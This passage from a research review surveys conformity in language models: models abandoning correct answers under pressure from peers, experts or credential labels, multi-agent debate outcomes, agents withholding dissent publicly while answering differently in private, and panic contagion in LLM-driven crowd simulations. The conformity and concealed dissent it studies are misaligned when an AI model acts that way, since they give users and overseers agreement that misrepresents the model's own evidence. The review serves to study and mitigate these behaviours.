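Other models had little influence on the reading questions, where the rate was only about five points above the tested models' error rate when answering alone. Friends had about as much influence as other models. In a second experiment, one human and one language model gave opposite answers. The tested models seldom changed their answers. When the human was an expert, they did so in 7% to 13% of trials, and 81% to 95% of those changes were towards the expert's answer. When the human was a friend, most changes were towards the language model's answer.

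Bajaj and Tiganj's experiments show an advantage for expertise, though their subtitle is about human experts mattering more than other LLMs. Being human didn't help the friends, and they didn't test a panel of expert models.

Soffer and colleagues found that a credential can have a similar effect even when it has little to do with the question. They described some peers as "safety-aligned" or "safety-audited" and the rest as lacking that status. They also varied what they told the model about itself. The conformity rates below are averaged over the two wordings.

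| What the prompt tells the model about itself | Majority has the credential | Majority lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| It has the credential | 23.5% | 2.9% |
| Nothing | 19.6% | 6.2% |
| It lacks the credential | 18.9% | 11.8% |

The middle row shows the effect of the credential alone, because the model there has no stated group. A wrong majority with the credential had three times the influence of one without it, although safety training is almost no evidence of whether a system can answer a science question. The other rows show that group membership also matters. Telling the model that it had the credential made it conform more to certified peers and less to uncertified ones.

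The highest conformity rate in the study, 35.8%, came when the model and the wrong majority both had the credential and the one correct peer did not. Soffer and colleagues say that a certified majority keeps its influence whatever the model's own status. This holds for the "audited" wording, but when the prompt called the model itself an unaligned system, its conformity to a safety-aligned majority was 14.9%, not significantly above the unlabelled rate.

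### Answers with no speaker

*Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (Hu and Qu, 2026) tested whether models conform when no speaker is named. Six small models (1.5 to 9 billion parameters) answered a question, saw six inserted lines that all asserted whichever wrong option the model had rated most likely, and answered again. When the lines said only "The answer is B", the models abandoned 66.5% of their right answers, compared with 10.3% after a plain request to check the answer. Labeling the lines "Person 1", "Person 2" and so on lowered the rate to 57.4%, and attributing them to a panel of expert professors raised it to 79.4%.

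In another test with two of the models, Hu and Qu kept the six lines and changed only a clause about their source. The rate was 98.7% for an expert, 98.9% for a retrieved reference, 97.0% with no source and 52.0% for an "unrelated random string". The last condition is close to the control that Rajasekaran and Vasileiou left out, a list of answers that the prompt says are random. The random label removed almost half of the effect. The rest presumably comes from the presence of the text alone, since the model had been told to attach no meaning to it. That share may well be different in larger models, because these models are small and their rates are far higher than those Soffer and colleagues found.

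### Votes that others can see

Deutsch and Gerard separated normative from informational influence by changing how exposed their students were. *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar method to six models, including GPT-4o, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5. Each model took part in an imaginary meeting of 20 people that had to choose, for example, whether to display an apple or a banana in a room. The prompt gave the model a private preference for one fruit, then reported that other participants preferred the other. A vote for the other participants' fruit counted as conformity.

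The experimenters then added one statement at a time and compared its effect with the opposite statement's, for instance that the model's vote was visible to the whole group or that it was secret. They mostly report how many models conformed more under one statement than under its opposite.

| Statement added to the prompt | Models that conformed more |
|---|---|
| The ballot is named | 4 of 6 |
| The vote will count in a performance review | 5 of 6 |
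| The peers are colleagues who will go on working with the model | 4 of 6 |
| The peers have seen the room and noted its colour and lighting | 5 of 6 |

Llama-3.1-8B did not conform in any of these conditions. GPT-5.1 barely responded to the named ballot but responded strongly to the performance review. Llama-3.1-70B conformed in every trial once the ballot was named, so its conformity rate could not rise further.

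Four models also conformed more to a speaker whom other participants had supported in made-up earlier discussions. When a new speaker had the same shirt colour as this popular speaker, three models conformed more and one conformed less.

The results have some weaknesses. The prompt supplied the preference, so the model wasn't giving up one of its own, and neither fruit was a wrong answer. Bito and colleagues repeated each prompt 120 times, but five of the models ran at or near a setting that makes them give almost the same answer every time, so the repetitions add little information. They also found that naming the ballot and having well-informed peers changed the activity in the early layers of Llama-3.1-70B in different directions. Two differently worded sentences would do that anyway, so this is weak evidence of two kinds of conformity.

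### A wish to fit in or a rule for weighing sources

Models in these experiments may be applying a rule about how much weight to give each source, with experts counting more than friends and certified systems more than uncertified ones. Such a rule would also explain why a retrieved reference was as persuasive as an expert in Hu and Qu's test, since a model can't seek approval from a reference. Bajaj and Tiganj similarly interpret the effect as a learned habit of treating expertise as strong evidence, because their models faced no social consequences for disagreeing.

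On the other reading, part of the effect depends on the model's relationship with the group. A colour is no evidence of reliability, yet it changed the answers. When Soffer and colleagues changed only what the model was told about itself, how closely it followed its peers also changed, although they were as reliable as before. The named ballot is the hardest result to explain as weighing sources, because a colleague's opinion about fruit is no better evidence when the vote is public.

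A source rule can explain the colour results if it is crude enough. Human writing often shows people believing insiders and doubting strangers, and Soffer and colleagues suggest that models learned this pattern from it without the motives behind it. They add that a general tendency to please can't fully explain the results, because it wouldn't make a model agree less with Group Green than with unlabelled peers.

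The ballot result could have a similar origin. A model trained on many accounts of office meetings can predict that an employee with an upcoming performance review will side with his colleagues, and it may simply write what that employee would do. The behaviour is normative in the sense that it depends on who is watching. But it doesn't require a wish to be accepted, so the word "normative" in the paper's title is best read as a description of the conditions.

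An experiment could narrow this down by combining the two designs. It would use questions that have a right answer, label the peers by group, and vary whether the model answers in public or in private. In the human study, the group had a large effect on public answers and a small one on private answers. If the same happened in models, the group effect would depend on being observed, and a rule about which sources are reliable couldn't explain it.

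### Reasoning and other remedies

Soffer and colleagues repeated their experiments with chain-of-thought prompting, which asks the model to explain its reasoning before answering. Conformity to an unlabelled majority fell from 13.3% to 6.7%. Conformity to in-group and out-group majorities was 8.1% and 5.6%, neither significantly different from 6.7%. On average, a correct outsider no longer made things worse. The researchers conclude that reasoning removes most of the identity effects.

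Some of the effect remains, however. The in-group and out-group rates still differ significantly, by 2.4 points, when compared directly. A correct peer from the model's own group also lowered conformity to an out-group majority, from 5.6% to 3.9%.

A lower conformity rate isn't always an improvement, because a model that ignores its peers also ignores them when they are right. Hussain and Nielbo therefore scored each remedy on resistance, the share of right answers that a model keeps when all its peers are wrong, and receptivity, the share of wrong answers that it corrects when all its peers are right. The table gives the change in each on MMLU, in percentage points.

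| Remedy | Resistance | Receptivity |
|---|---|---|
| A peer gives a different wrong answer (Devil's Advocate) | +1.5 | −3.7 |
| A condensed prompt (Question Distillation) | +5.1 | −5.8 |
| An independent-minded persona (Empowered Persona) | +4.5 | −9.5 |
| A request to reflect on the answer (Reflection) | +7.9 | −15.3 |
| An instruction to switch only for a reason the model can name | +4.9 | −10.7 |
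| Reasoning before answering | +2.6 | +2.2 |

Whether such a trade is worthwhile depends on how often each situation comes up. Let *x* be the share of questions on which the model is right alone and its peers all give the same wrong answer, and *y* the share on which it is wrong and they are all right. On these questions a remedy changes accuracy by

*x* · (change in resistance) + *y* · (change in receptivity)

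For Reflection, the change in accuracy is 7.9*x* − 15.3*y*, which is positive only if *x* is more than about 1.9 times *y*. If the model were right against its peers on 5% of questions and wrong against them on 10%, Reflection would lower its accuracy by about 1.1 points. In a group of similar models working on questions that most of them can answer, a lone error should be more common than a lone right answer, so Reflection would usually lower accuracy.

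Reasoning is the only remedy in the table that improved both scores, although neither gain was significant over the whole exam. The gains were concentrated in mathematics and the physical sciences, where a model can work out the answer. In those subjects, resistance rose by 7.2 points and receptivity by 9.6. In subjects that depend on recall, neither score changed significantly. On GPQA, which consists of very hard science questions that these models usually get wrong, reasoning raised resistance by 4.7 points and cut receptivity by 10.0, much like the other remedies. Hussain and Nielbo divided the subjects after seeing the pattern, so the result needs to be confirmed on new questions.

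Their explanation is that a prompt can only shift the balance between the model's first answer and its peers' answers, while a correct derivation adds evidence that came from neither. They expect that looking up a source or running a program would help in the same way, but haven't tested it. Soffer and colleagues recommend that each agent commit to an answer before it sees anyone else's, which would keep labels from influencing its first judgement, but they don't measure how well this works.

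## Debates in which several models answer each other

Developers usually organise exchanges between real models as multi-agent debate, in which several models answer a question, read each other's answers and answer again over one or more rounds. Unlike invented peers, whose answers are fixed, each model can revise its answer, so one agent's good argument may correct the rest and a bad one may mislead them.

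### How a debate runs

Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, set out the procedure that many later researchers have copied:

1. Each agent answers the question alone and explains its reasoning.
2. A program copies the other agents' answers into each agent's context and asks it to use them as advice and give an updated answer.
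3. Each agent answers again.
4. The program repeats steps 2 and 3 for a fixed number of rounds, then takes the most common answer as the group's.

In one example, two agents had to count the gems in a chest with 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. The first agent answered 225 and the second gave the right answer, 595. In the next round the first agent accepted the second's figure of 140 rubies but used a wrong formula for the emeralds and got 560. A round later it agreed on 595. Debate is meant to correct errors in this way, but the transcript doesn't show whether the first agent checked the sum or just adopted the second's answer.

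Most of the tests used three copies of a 2023 ChatGPT model and two rounds. On arithmetic, a single agent was right 67.0% of the time, a majority vote without discussion 69.0%, and a debate 81.8%. On school maths problems, the figures were 77.0%, 81.0% and 85.0%, but the four-point gap between voting and debate is within the margin of error. Some groups reached the right answer even though every agent had started with a wrong one.

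Du and colleagues also found that groups often settled on a wrong answer and confidently affirmed it. The agents were "relatively agreeable", and prompts that encouraged them to stick to their own solutions led to longer debates and better final answers.

### Right to wrong and wrong to right

Whether a round of debate helps depends on two rates. The right-to-wrong rate, *w*, is the share of correct agents that switch to a wrong answer. The wrong-to-right rate, *r*, is the share of incorrect agents that switch to the right one. If a share *p* of the agents is right before the round, the share afterwards is

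*p′* = *p*(1 − *w*) + (1 − *p*)*r*

Debate raises accuracy only if it corrects more agents than it misleads, that is, if (1 − *p*)*r* is greater than *pw*, where *p* is the share of agents that start out right, *w* is the share of those that are misled, and *r* is the share of the others that are corrected. If 70% of agents start out right, 10% of those are misled and 20% of the others are corrected, accuracy falls from 70% to 69%. A wrong agent is twice as likely to change as a right one, but there are more than twice as many right agents. If only 40% start out right, the same two rates raise accuracy to 48%.

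Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, ran debates in groups of three with every mix of GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, the weakest model. Each group debated 100 questions per task for two rounds, and the researchers repeated each test five times. The table shows majority-vote accuracy before and after debate for five of the ten groups.

| Group | Common sense | MMLU | School maths |
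|---|---|---|---|
| Three GPT-4o-mini | 75.6% → 74.8% | 81.4% → 82.2% | 94.0% → 94.4% |
| Three Llama | 63.0% → 58.6% | 61.6% → 57.8% | 87.6% → 84.2% |
| One GPT-4o-mini, two Llama | 66.2% → 64.4% | 65.0% → 68.0% | 88.4% → 92.8% |
| Two Llama, one Mistral | 58.2% → 50.2% | 51.8% → 43.6% | 82.6% → 75.8% |
| One of each | 66.6% → 65.4% | 57.8% → 63.4% | 86.8% → 90.2% |

Debate lowered accuracy in 21 of the 30 combinations of group and task, including all ten on common sense. Many of the changes are no bigger than the margin of error, but accuracy is unlikely to have fallen in all ten common-sense combinations by chance. More agents switched from right to wrong than from wrong to right. Correct agents switched most often when nobody else in the group agreed with them. Similarly, models shown answers from invented peers switch most often when all the peers are wrong.

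Diversity helped the mixed groups only under some conditions. With one agent of each kind, debate raised accuracy on MMLU by 5.6 points, to 63.4%. But GPT-4o-mini scored 82.6% on its own, so debate recovered only a small part of the accuracy lost by giving two of the three votes to weaker models. Du and colleagues got a better result by pairing ChatGPT with Google's Bard on 20 maths problems. ChatGPT solved 14 alone, Bard 11, and the pair 17. These two models were closer in ability and presumably made different mistakes, though 20 problems are too few for a firm conclusion.

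### Changes that would have happened anyway

Wynn and colleagues compared answers before and after debate, so their figures include changes that the peers didn't cause, such as those a model may make because it is asked again. In *Persona Inconstancy in Multi-Agent LLM Collaboration* (2024), Baltaji, Hemmatian and Varshney had described two other kinds of change that aren't conformity, in debates between agents that were assigned nationalities. Some agents ended up with opinions that they hadn't held before the discussion and that nobody had expressed during it. In about one interaction in 2,000, an agent claimed a different nationality from its own, often after someone mentioned a country that wasn't represented.

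Researchers can separate these changes from peer influence by asking each agent to reconsider without showing it any peers. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) did this with five copies of GPT-4o on 4,900 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The study used 1,040 questions on which the five first answers differed, for a total of 5,200 answers. Each agent then answered again in three separate conversations, all starting from its first answer. In one it reconsidered alone, in another it saw its peers' answers, and in the third it also saw their reasoning.

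The agents changed 37.0% of their answers when they reconsidered alone, 46.9% when they saw their peers' answers and 50.6% when they saw the reasoning too. So most of the changes in an ordinary debate on these questions might have happened without peers. The rate is high partly because the questions selected were ones the agents had already disagreed about.

Hao and colleagues count a change as conformity only if the agent kept its answer when reconsidering alone but adopted a peer's answer after seeing one. Their counts give the two rates directly:

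| Cause of the change | Right to wrong | Wrong to right |
|---|---|---|
| Reconsidering alone | 452 of 1,918 (23.6%) | 727 of 3,282 (22.2%) |
| Seeing peers' answers, for agents that had kept their answer when alone | 295 of 1,466 (20.1%) | 349 of 1,811 (19.3%) |

The rates are nearly equal in both rows. Accuracy still rose because 63% of the first answers to these disputed questions were wrong, so there were more wrong answers to correct than right answers to spoil. Debate can help most when agents start out disagreeing and are often wrong.

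Despite the equal rates, the agents weakly favoured right answers over wrong ones. Almost half of the 1,811 wrong agents had no peer with the right answer, so copying couldn't have corrected them. Hao and colleagues therefore compared right agents with wrong agents that had at least one correct peer, and adjusted for how many peers shared the agent's first answer. In this comparison, 33% of the wrong agents switched to the right answer and 24% of the right agents switched to a wrong one.

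The debate didn't improve the group's decisions. Over all 4,900 questions, the majority vote was right 76.2% of the time on the first answers and 77.35% after each agent reconsidered alone. It was still 77.35% after a debate with full reasoning, which corrected 107 group answers and made another 107 wrong, while using 57% more text. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) similarly found, as Hao and colleagues report, that a simple vote on the first answers accounts for much of the improvement that others had credited to debate.

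These results come from a single round between copies of an older model. When reconsidering alone on the same benchmark, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 11.9% of its answers and Qwen3-Plus changed 74.1%, so one model's rate is a poor guide to another's. In all eight combinations of model and benchmark that Hao and colleagues tried, the models changed at least as many answers from wrong to right as from right to wrong. Wynn and colleagues found the reverse with smaller models. Starting accuracy may explain the difference, since Hao and colleagues looked only at disputed questions.

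### What arguments add

In the GPT-4o groups, seeing peers' reasoning, which is supposed to give debate its advantage over voting, led agents to change more answers but did not make the changes any better. In these groups, 487 agents kept their answer until they saw their peers' reasoning, then adopted a peer's answer. Of these, 146 moved from wrong to right, 166 from right to wrong, and 175 from one wrong answer to another.

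A second experiment shows why. Hao and colleagues told a model that it had answered a question correctly, then showed it one peer's wrong answer. They varied what the peer wrote. The table shows how often the model adopted the wrong answer in 500 cases.

| What the peer wrote | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| The wrong answer only | 64.4% | 20.0% | 23.4% |
| The answer and a claim that it was correct | 64.8% | 23.8% | 37.8% |
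| The answer and general text that didn't address the question | 78.2% | 11.8% | 36.4% |
| The answer and a plausible but wrong argument | 87.0% | 37.2% | 54.4% |

The cases came from questions on which GPT-4o had appeared easy to mislead, so its rates are higher than they would be in ordinary debates, and comparing it with the other models is unfair. The comparison between rows is more useful, and it shows that a plausible wrong argument was the most persuasive message for all three models. Debate will both correct and mislead a model that can't tell good arguments from bad ones.

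The number of correct peers also matters a great deal. In another test, experimenters chose the answers that GPT-4o saw from four peers. GPT-4o was right 5.6% of the time when no peer was right, 14.0% with one correct peer, 61.2% with two and 89.2% with three. A lone correct agent seldom persuades a group, though debate would be most valuable in that situation.

### When a correct minority can win

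Voting can't help when no agent has enough information to find the answer alone. Psychologists call such a problem a hidden profile. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, built one around a hiring decision. Five agents read a shared briefing that gives three good findings for the weaker of two candidates and one for the stronger. Each agent also has private notes. Most agents' notes still leave the weaker candidate ahead, but all the notes combined favour the stronger one. In each of three rounds, each agent publishes a recommendation and may share one of its notes.

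After each round, Mansuri and colleagues use a separate prompt to ask every agent for its answer again, telling it that nobody else will see this one. They compare the public and private answers to identify when an agent publicly sides with the majority against its previous private answer. They don't claim that the private answer is what the model believes.

They also give a simple model of how a correct minority grows or dies out. Suppose that nearly every agent in a large group is wrong and a few are privately right. Three quantities matter:

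- The withholding rate, *c*, is the chance that an agent who disagrees with the majority states the majority's answer anyway.
- The internalisation rate, *a*, is the chance that its private answer then changes too.
- The net correction rate, *γ*, measures how much open disagreement helps. When agents reconsider because of it, they may move towards the right answer or away from it, and *γ* is positive only if they end up right more than half the time.

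In each round the minority loses agents in proportion to *ca*, because some of them go along with the majority and stay there. It gains in proportion to (1 − *c*)*γ*, because the agents who speak up cause others to reconsider. The minority grows if (1 − *c*)*γ* is greater than *ca*, which means that *c* must be below a critical rate:

*c*\* = *γ* / (*γ* + *a*)

If *a* is 0.5 and *γ* is 0.6, the critical rate is about 0.55. At a withholding rate of 0.3, the gain (0.42) exceeds the loss (0.15) and the correct minority grows. At 0.8, the gain is 0.12 and the loss is 0.40, so the minority disappears. If agents agreed with the majority in public but never changed their private answers, *a* would be zero and the minority could recover at any withholding rate below 1.

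Mansuri and colleagues tested nine models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, and found that a team gained less from discussion the further its withholding rate lay above its critical rate. The same held on two of three other benchmarks. The pattern was unclear on the third, MuSiQue, because reconsidering made answers worse on balance. Discussion helped most on HiddenBench, where each private clue rules out one wrong option and so gives its holder a clear reason to object.

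Forcing agents to always state the majority's answer nearly eliminated the gain, which suggests that withholding disagreement causes part of the loss. Forbidding this helped only one of the four models in this test, GPT-4o-mini. The other three already gave the same answers in public and in private, so they were not hiding any disagreement.

Switching reasoning off increased the gain from discussion. This seems to conflict with the experiments in which reasoning before answering made models conform less to wrong peers, but the tasks differ. A model can solve a maths problem by thinking harder, but it can't deduce what is in another agent's notes. The reasoning models also tended to share notes that supported their own answer, which kept decisive evidence from the team. GPT-4o-mini, though a weaker model, shared more of that evidence and gained more from discussion.

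The experiment is narrower than a real debate because agents exchanged only recommendations and notes and couldn't argue. The internalisation rate is also hard to interpret because it counts agents whose public and private answers both moved to the majority's, and ordinary persuasion would produce the same change.

### What a unanimous vote is worth

Suppose five agents each answer a question with two possible answers, and each is right 70% of the time independently of the others. The majority is right 83.7% of the time. But the size of the majority carries information too:

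| First vote | How often it happens | How often the majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 17.0% | 98.6% |
| 4 to 1 | 38.9% | 92.7% |
| 3 to 2 | 44.1% | 70.0% |

If five agents independently answer a yes-or-no question and each is right 70% of the time, a unanimous vote is strong evidence because they rarely all make the same mistake. A 3–2 vote is no better than one agent's answer. If the agents then discuss the question until everyone adopts the majority's view, every vote becomes unanimous, but the group is still right 83.7% of the time, just as it was under majority voting before the discussion. A reader who treats the final agreement as independent will estimate a 1.4% chance of error when the actual chance is 16.3%.

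Agents can make the same mistakes even if they never see each other's answers. Suppose five copies of one model share a misconception on a fifth of all questions and all give the same wrong answer to those. On the rest, each copy is independently right 87.5% of the time. Each is then right 70% of the time overall, but a unanimous vote is right only about 67% of the time.

The five GPT-4o agents gave unanimous first answers on 3,852 of the 4,900 questions, or 79%. Five independent agents, each 75% accurate, would all have been right on only about 24% of the questions and would almost never have agreed on a wrong answer. If the GPT-4o agents were each about as accurate as the single agent that Hao and colleagues tested, they were wrong on roughly one in seven of the questions on which they agreed.

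Discussion tends to make agents agree even if nobody asks them to. In *The Social Laboratory* (2025), copies of the small model Llama-3.2-3B held 362 debates under a neutral moderator. After three rounds, their positions had an average similarity score of 0.88, and seven-round debates ended in closer agreement. Copies of the same model probably sound alike from the start, so the score overstates how much the debates changed their positions, but their arguments did vary most in the first round.

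A model's agreement with its peers can also hide how it reached its answer. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) asked models questions such as the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia stands. To answer "Madrid", a model must first work out "Spain", which appears nowhere in the conversation. Scripted peers then all gave a wrong answer, such as "Rome". With three such peers, 8% of Qwen3.5-4B agents gave in, compared with 25% for Gemma-4-E4B, 39% for Qwen3.6-27B and 90% for Llama-3.1-8B.

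Ni and Zou examined each agent as it began its second answer, using a method that translates a model's internal activity into the words that activity makes more likely. In agents that gave in, the unspoken country or city was among the top 100 words more often than an unrelated one. The difference was 85 percentage points in Qwen3.5-4B, 24 in Gemma, 22 in Qwen3.6-27B and 3 in Llama.

"Silent dissent" is a strong name for this, because a model can work out "Spain" just by reading the question. Ni and Zou say they mean a represented premise, not a belief. Still, the result shows that an agent can state the majority's answer while its internal activity contains a step towards a different one, so counting such an agent as persuaded would overstate the evidence.

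### Remedies

Telling agents to aim for accuracy doesn't seem to stop them from abandoning correct answers. Wynn and colleagues told theirs that they would receive a payoff for each correct answer and should maximise it. The agents were no less likely to do this, and in many cases they did it more often.

Asking agents to be independent blocks good influence along with bad, as Hussain and Nielbo found with invented peers. Hao and colleagues used a model to predict which agents were likely to adopt a peer's answer and gave the riskiest 20% a prompt that encouraged independence. In that group, right-to-wrong adoptions fell by 1.4 points and wrong-to-right ones by 2.1, with no detectable effect on accuracy. The same prompt raised accuracy by 14.6 points when the researchers used the answer key to pick agents that were right and at high risk of being misled. Without an answer key, as is the case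 outside experiments, this approach needs another way to check answers.

Encouraging honesty worked better in the hidden-profile tests. When Mansuri and colleagues told agents that a lone correct dissent was worth more to the team than agreement, the agents withheld less and the team gained more from discussion. Telling them the team valued cohesion had the opposite effect. The honesty prompt has an advantage over a plain request for independence because it asks agents to reveal disagreement without asking them to ignore anyone.

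Assigning an agent to dissent has a weaker record. Soffer and colleagues found that an unlabelled dissenter helped little even when it was correct, and an assigned dissenter won't always be correct. Hiding identities should help where models give too much weight to labels such as "expert" or "safety-audited", but models also follow peers with no labels.

In standard debate, agents already answer privately first, and they still abandon those answers. Whether an agent can still see its own answer matters, though. When Ni and Zou replaced Qwen3.5-4B's earlier answer with a note that it had submitted one, the share of agents that gave in to their peers rose from 8% to 89%. A developer who hides names should therefore make sure each agent can still tell which answer was its own.

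Keeping the first answers also helps the person who reads the result. If the program reports that five agents split 3–2 before discussion and agreed afterward, the reader knows that their agreement is much weaker evidence than five matching first answers would be.

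## Simulations and tests that give one agent a strong emotion

Researchers can mark agents' answers in a debate as right or wrong, but they can't do this with emotional tone. To test whether tone spreads, they usually give one agent a strong emotion and observe the agents around it, much as some experimenters have had an actor show symptoms in front of volunteers. Some of these studies use characters in a simulated crowd, and others use models doing ordinary tasks.

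### A crowd that runs on a language model

*How Affect Propagates Among LLM Agents* (Durupinar, 2026) simulates crowds in which a language model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, plays every person. Each simulation has 10 to 26 agents in a setting such as a plaza, a concert or a building where an alarm is sounding. A conventional crowd simulator moves the agents and keeps them from colliding, while the language model controls their emotions and expressions.

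Two numbers between −1 and 1 describe each agent's emotional state. Valence runs from unpleasant to pleasant, and arousal runs from calm to excited. Panic combines low valence with high arousal, and joy is high on both. Every three seconds or so, each agent goes through the same loop:

1. **Perception.** The program works out what the agent could see and hear. An agent sees people up to 8 metres away, if they are in its field of view and nothing blocks them, and hears a scream up to 20 metres away. It never learns another agent's valence or arousal.
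2. **Description.** A fixed template turns this into text, such as how many people look fearful and how far away the nearest one is.
3. **Appraisal.** The model reads the text together with the agent's personality, goal, situation, current valence and arousal, and up to six short notes about recent events. It replies with a target valence and a target arousal.
4. **Expression.** In the same reply, the model chooses a face, a gesture, a sound and a way of moving, which the neighbours can then perceive.

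The program doesn't jump straight to the target. It applies the rule

new value = (1 − λ) · old value + λ · target

to valence and arousal separately, with λ set to 0.5. Suppose an agent has a valence of 0.1 and the model, on reading that a neighbour is screaming, returns a target of −0.7. The agent's valence becomes −0.3. If the next target is also −0.7, it becomes −0.5.

Older crowd simulations contain a rule that passes emotion from one agent to the next. ASCRIBE, for example, multiplies the sender's expressiveness by the strength of the channel and the receiver's openness. Durupinar wrote no such rule, so emotion can spread only through the language model's interpretation of what the neighbours are doing. This makes the simulation closer to social appraisal than to mimicry. Durupinar acknowledges that describing the neighbours in the prompt builds in some influence, and treats the pattern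 of the spread as the real finding.

### Alarm travelling down a line

In one scenario, 26 agents stood in a lane 80 metres long, and the prompt contained no information about their situation. Four agents at one end started with a valence of −0.85 and an arousal of 0.85. Durupinar also made these four highly neurotic (anxiety-prone) so that they would keep showing their alarm. An agent counted as panicking when its valence was below 0 and its arousal above 0.35.

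Over 30 runs, panic spread outward from the four agents at roughly 0.96 metres per second (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.49). It reached 63% of the line on average, with a range of 19% to 100% across runs. Of the agents within 12 metres of the source, 97% panicked, compared with 15% at the far end.

The speed is a rough figure for the agents who panicked and excludes those the alarm never reached. A later check with ten runs at the same settings gave an average of 1.26 metres per second.

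The strongest evidence of influence comes from a test in which Durupinar hid some or all of the agents' expressions from their neighbours. The table gives the share of appraisals in which agents other than the original four were panicking.

| What agents could perceive of each other | In panic |
|---|---|
| All expressions | 60% |
| Voices only | 48% |
| Gestures only | 31% |
| Movement only | 17% |
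| Faces only | 16% |
| No expressions | 9% |

Everything else stayed the same, including the personalities, so most of the panic depended on perceiving the others. Panic levels vary, though. In another set of runs in the same lane, Gemini agents were in panic in only 23% of appraisals.

Voices had the most influence mainly because they carry in every direction. Agents that perceived an alarmed gesture were in panic 80% of the time, compared with 78% for an alarmed voice and 60% for a fearful face. In the short reasons that the model logged, a fearful face tended to count as someone's private feeling, while a person pointing or shielding themselves counted as a sign of danger. If those reasons are accurate, much of this spread of panic is social appraisal.

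### When everyone hears the same alarm

The evidence is weaker in scenarios where all the agents have their own reason for fear. In the evacuation, all 24 agents were told in the prompt that an alarm was sounding and that it might be real, a drill or a mistake. One agent started in a panic. Over the run, the crowd's average arousal rose from 0.24 to 0.69 and its valence fell from −0.12 to −0.35. Arousal was 0.62 for agents with alarmed neighbours and 0.44 for those with calm ones.

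The sounding alarm is a shared cause that could explain all of this. To look for influence between agents, Durupinar tested whether the share of alarmed neighbours at one step predicted an agent's change in emotion at the next. Having all neighbours alarmed, rather than none, predicted an extra fall of 0.030 in valence and an extra rise of 0.026 in arousal, which are small changes on a scale from −1 to 1.

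Even those effects became indistinguishable from zero (0.002 for valence and −0.008 for arousal) when Durupinar added run fixed effects, which compare each moment only with other moments in the same run, and allowed for a steady drift over time. The original association probably came from differences between runs or from the general rise in alarm. A crowd with more anxious agents will have more alarmed neighbours and more agents whose mood is falling, even if the agents don't affect one another.

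Durupinar therefore bases the claim of contagion in the evacuation on the crowd's trajectory and the comparison between neighbourhoods, neither of which can rule out the shared alarm as the cause. The step-by-step effect held up under the same check in the calm plaza, where nothing else was frightening the agents. An alarmed neighbourhood there predicted a fall of 0.074 in valence and a rise of 0.072 in arousal, although only 9 of the 20 runs contained any alarmed neighbourhood.

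The concert simulation, in which one of the 14 agents began elated, has the same problem. The crowd's average valence rose from 0.11 to 0.52 and its arousal from 0.16 to 0.83. Having cheerful neighbours predicted a slight rise in an agent's valence at the next step (0.033) but a slight fall in its arousal (−0.011), so Durupinar attributes the excitement to the concert itself. Every concert run included the elated agent, so the results don't show how happy the audience would have been without it.

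### Alarm as an epidemic

Researchers who model crowds often use equations from the study of disease. Durupinar applied such equations to a version of the evacuation in which agents reached a safe assembly area and stayed there. On average, 5% of the agents were alarmed at the start. The share rose to 47% within 20 seconds, then fell and settled at about 22%.

The SIS model (susceptible, infected, susceptible) describes a disease that people can catch again after they recover. If *I* is the share of the crowd that is infected, or here alarmed, then

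d*I*/d*t* = *bI*(1 − *I*) − *gI*

The first term is the rate of new cases. It depends on how many agents are alarmed (*I*), how many are still calm (1 − *I*), and how easily alarm passes between them (*b*). The second term is the rate at which alarmed agents calm down, where *g* is the recovery rate. On the plateau the two terms are equal, so *b*(1 − *I*) = *g*, which gives

*I*\* = 1 − *g*/*b*

Durupinar fitted the model to each of the 20 runs separately and got a median *b*/*g* of 1.4, which predicts a plateau of 1 − 1/1.4, or 28.6%. For illustration, suppose *g* is 0.10 per second and *b* is 0.14. When 5% of the crowd is alarmed, about 0.67% of the crowd becomes alarmed each second and 0.50% calms down, so alarm grows slowly. When 47% is alarmed, 3.5% becomes alarmed each second and 4.7% calms down, so alarm shrinks. The two rates are equal when 28.6% is alarmed.

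The observed 22% is lower than the model's 28.6%, and would need a ratio of about 1.28. The gap isn't a serious problem for the model, because the 22% is an average over runs whose plateaus ranged from 0% to 76%, and its confidence interval (12% to 31%) includes 28.6%. A median run also needn't match the average of all runs.

An SIS model with fixed *b* and *g* cannot explain the peak. When it starts at 5%, the alarmed share climbs towards its plateau and never passes it, so it cannot rise to 47% and then fall to 22%. Something must have changed during the run. Most likely, the agents reached a place the prompt had described as safe, which is another shared cause. Durupinar considers the hypothesis of epidemic-like spread only partly supported.

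SIS still fitted better than SIR, a model in which people become immune after recovery, with a typical error of 7.6 percentage points against 12.8. Under SIR the alarm must eventually die out, whereas these agents could calm down and panic again. A version of SIS with a critical mass, in which alarm spreads disproportionately faster as more of the crowd is alarmed, fitted no better than plain SIS. A good fit isn't evidence that alarm passes from agent to agent, because a crowd of isolated agents who respond to an alarm and later to a safe place could follow a similar curve.

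### Anxious crowds, calm agents and provocateurs

Personality had a large effect. Durupinar repeated the evacuation with no panicking agent and varied the crowd's average neuroticism on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Average neuroticism | Appraisals in panic | Appraisals with visible alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 30% | 4% |
| 0.6 | 83% | 70% |
| 0.9 | 92% | 98% |

Panic built up gradually in the calmest crowd and much faster in the others, which Durupinar takes as a sign of contagion. But here too, each agent could have panicked independently. In tests of a single agent outside the simulation, the same scene of alarmed people produced a valence of −0.60 in a neurotic agent and −0.20 in a stable one. The simulation had no neurotic crowd whose members couldn't perceive each other, so how much of the panic came from contagion is unknown.

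Calm agents helped a little. Durupinar replaced two or four members of the crowd with organised, friendly and very stable agents, who called out reassurance in nearly every appraisal. The rest of the crowd showed alarm in 46% of appraisals with no calm agents, 40% with two and 31% with four. Panic, measured by valence and arousal, fell only from 77% to 69%. The effect was much weaker than that of an ally in Asch's experiments, possibly because the alarm in the prompt keeps sounding no matter what the agents say.

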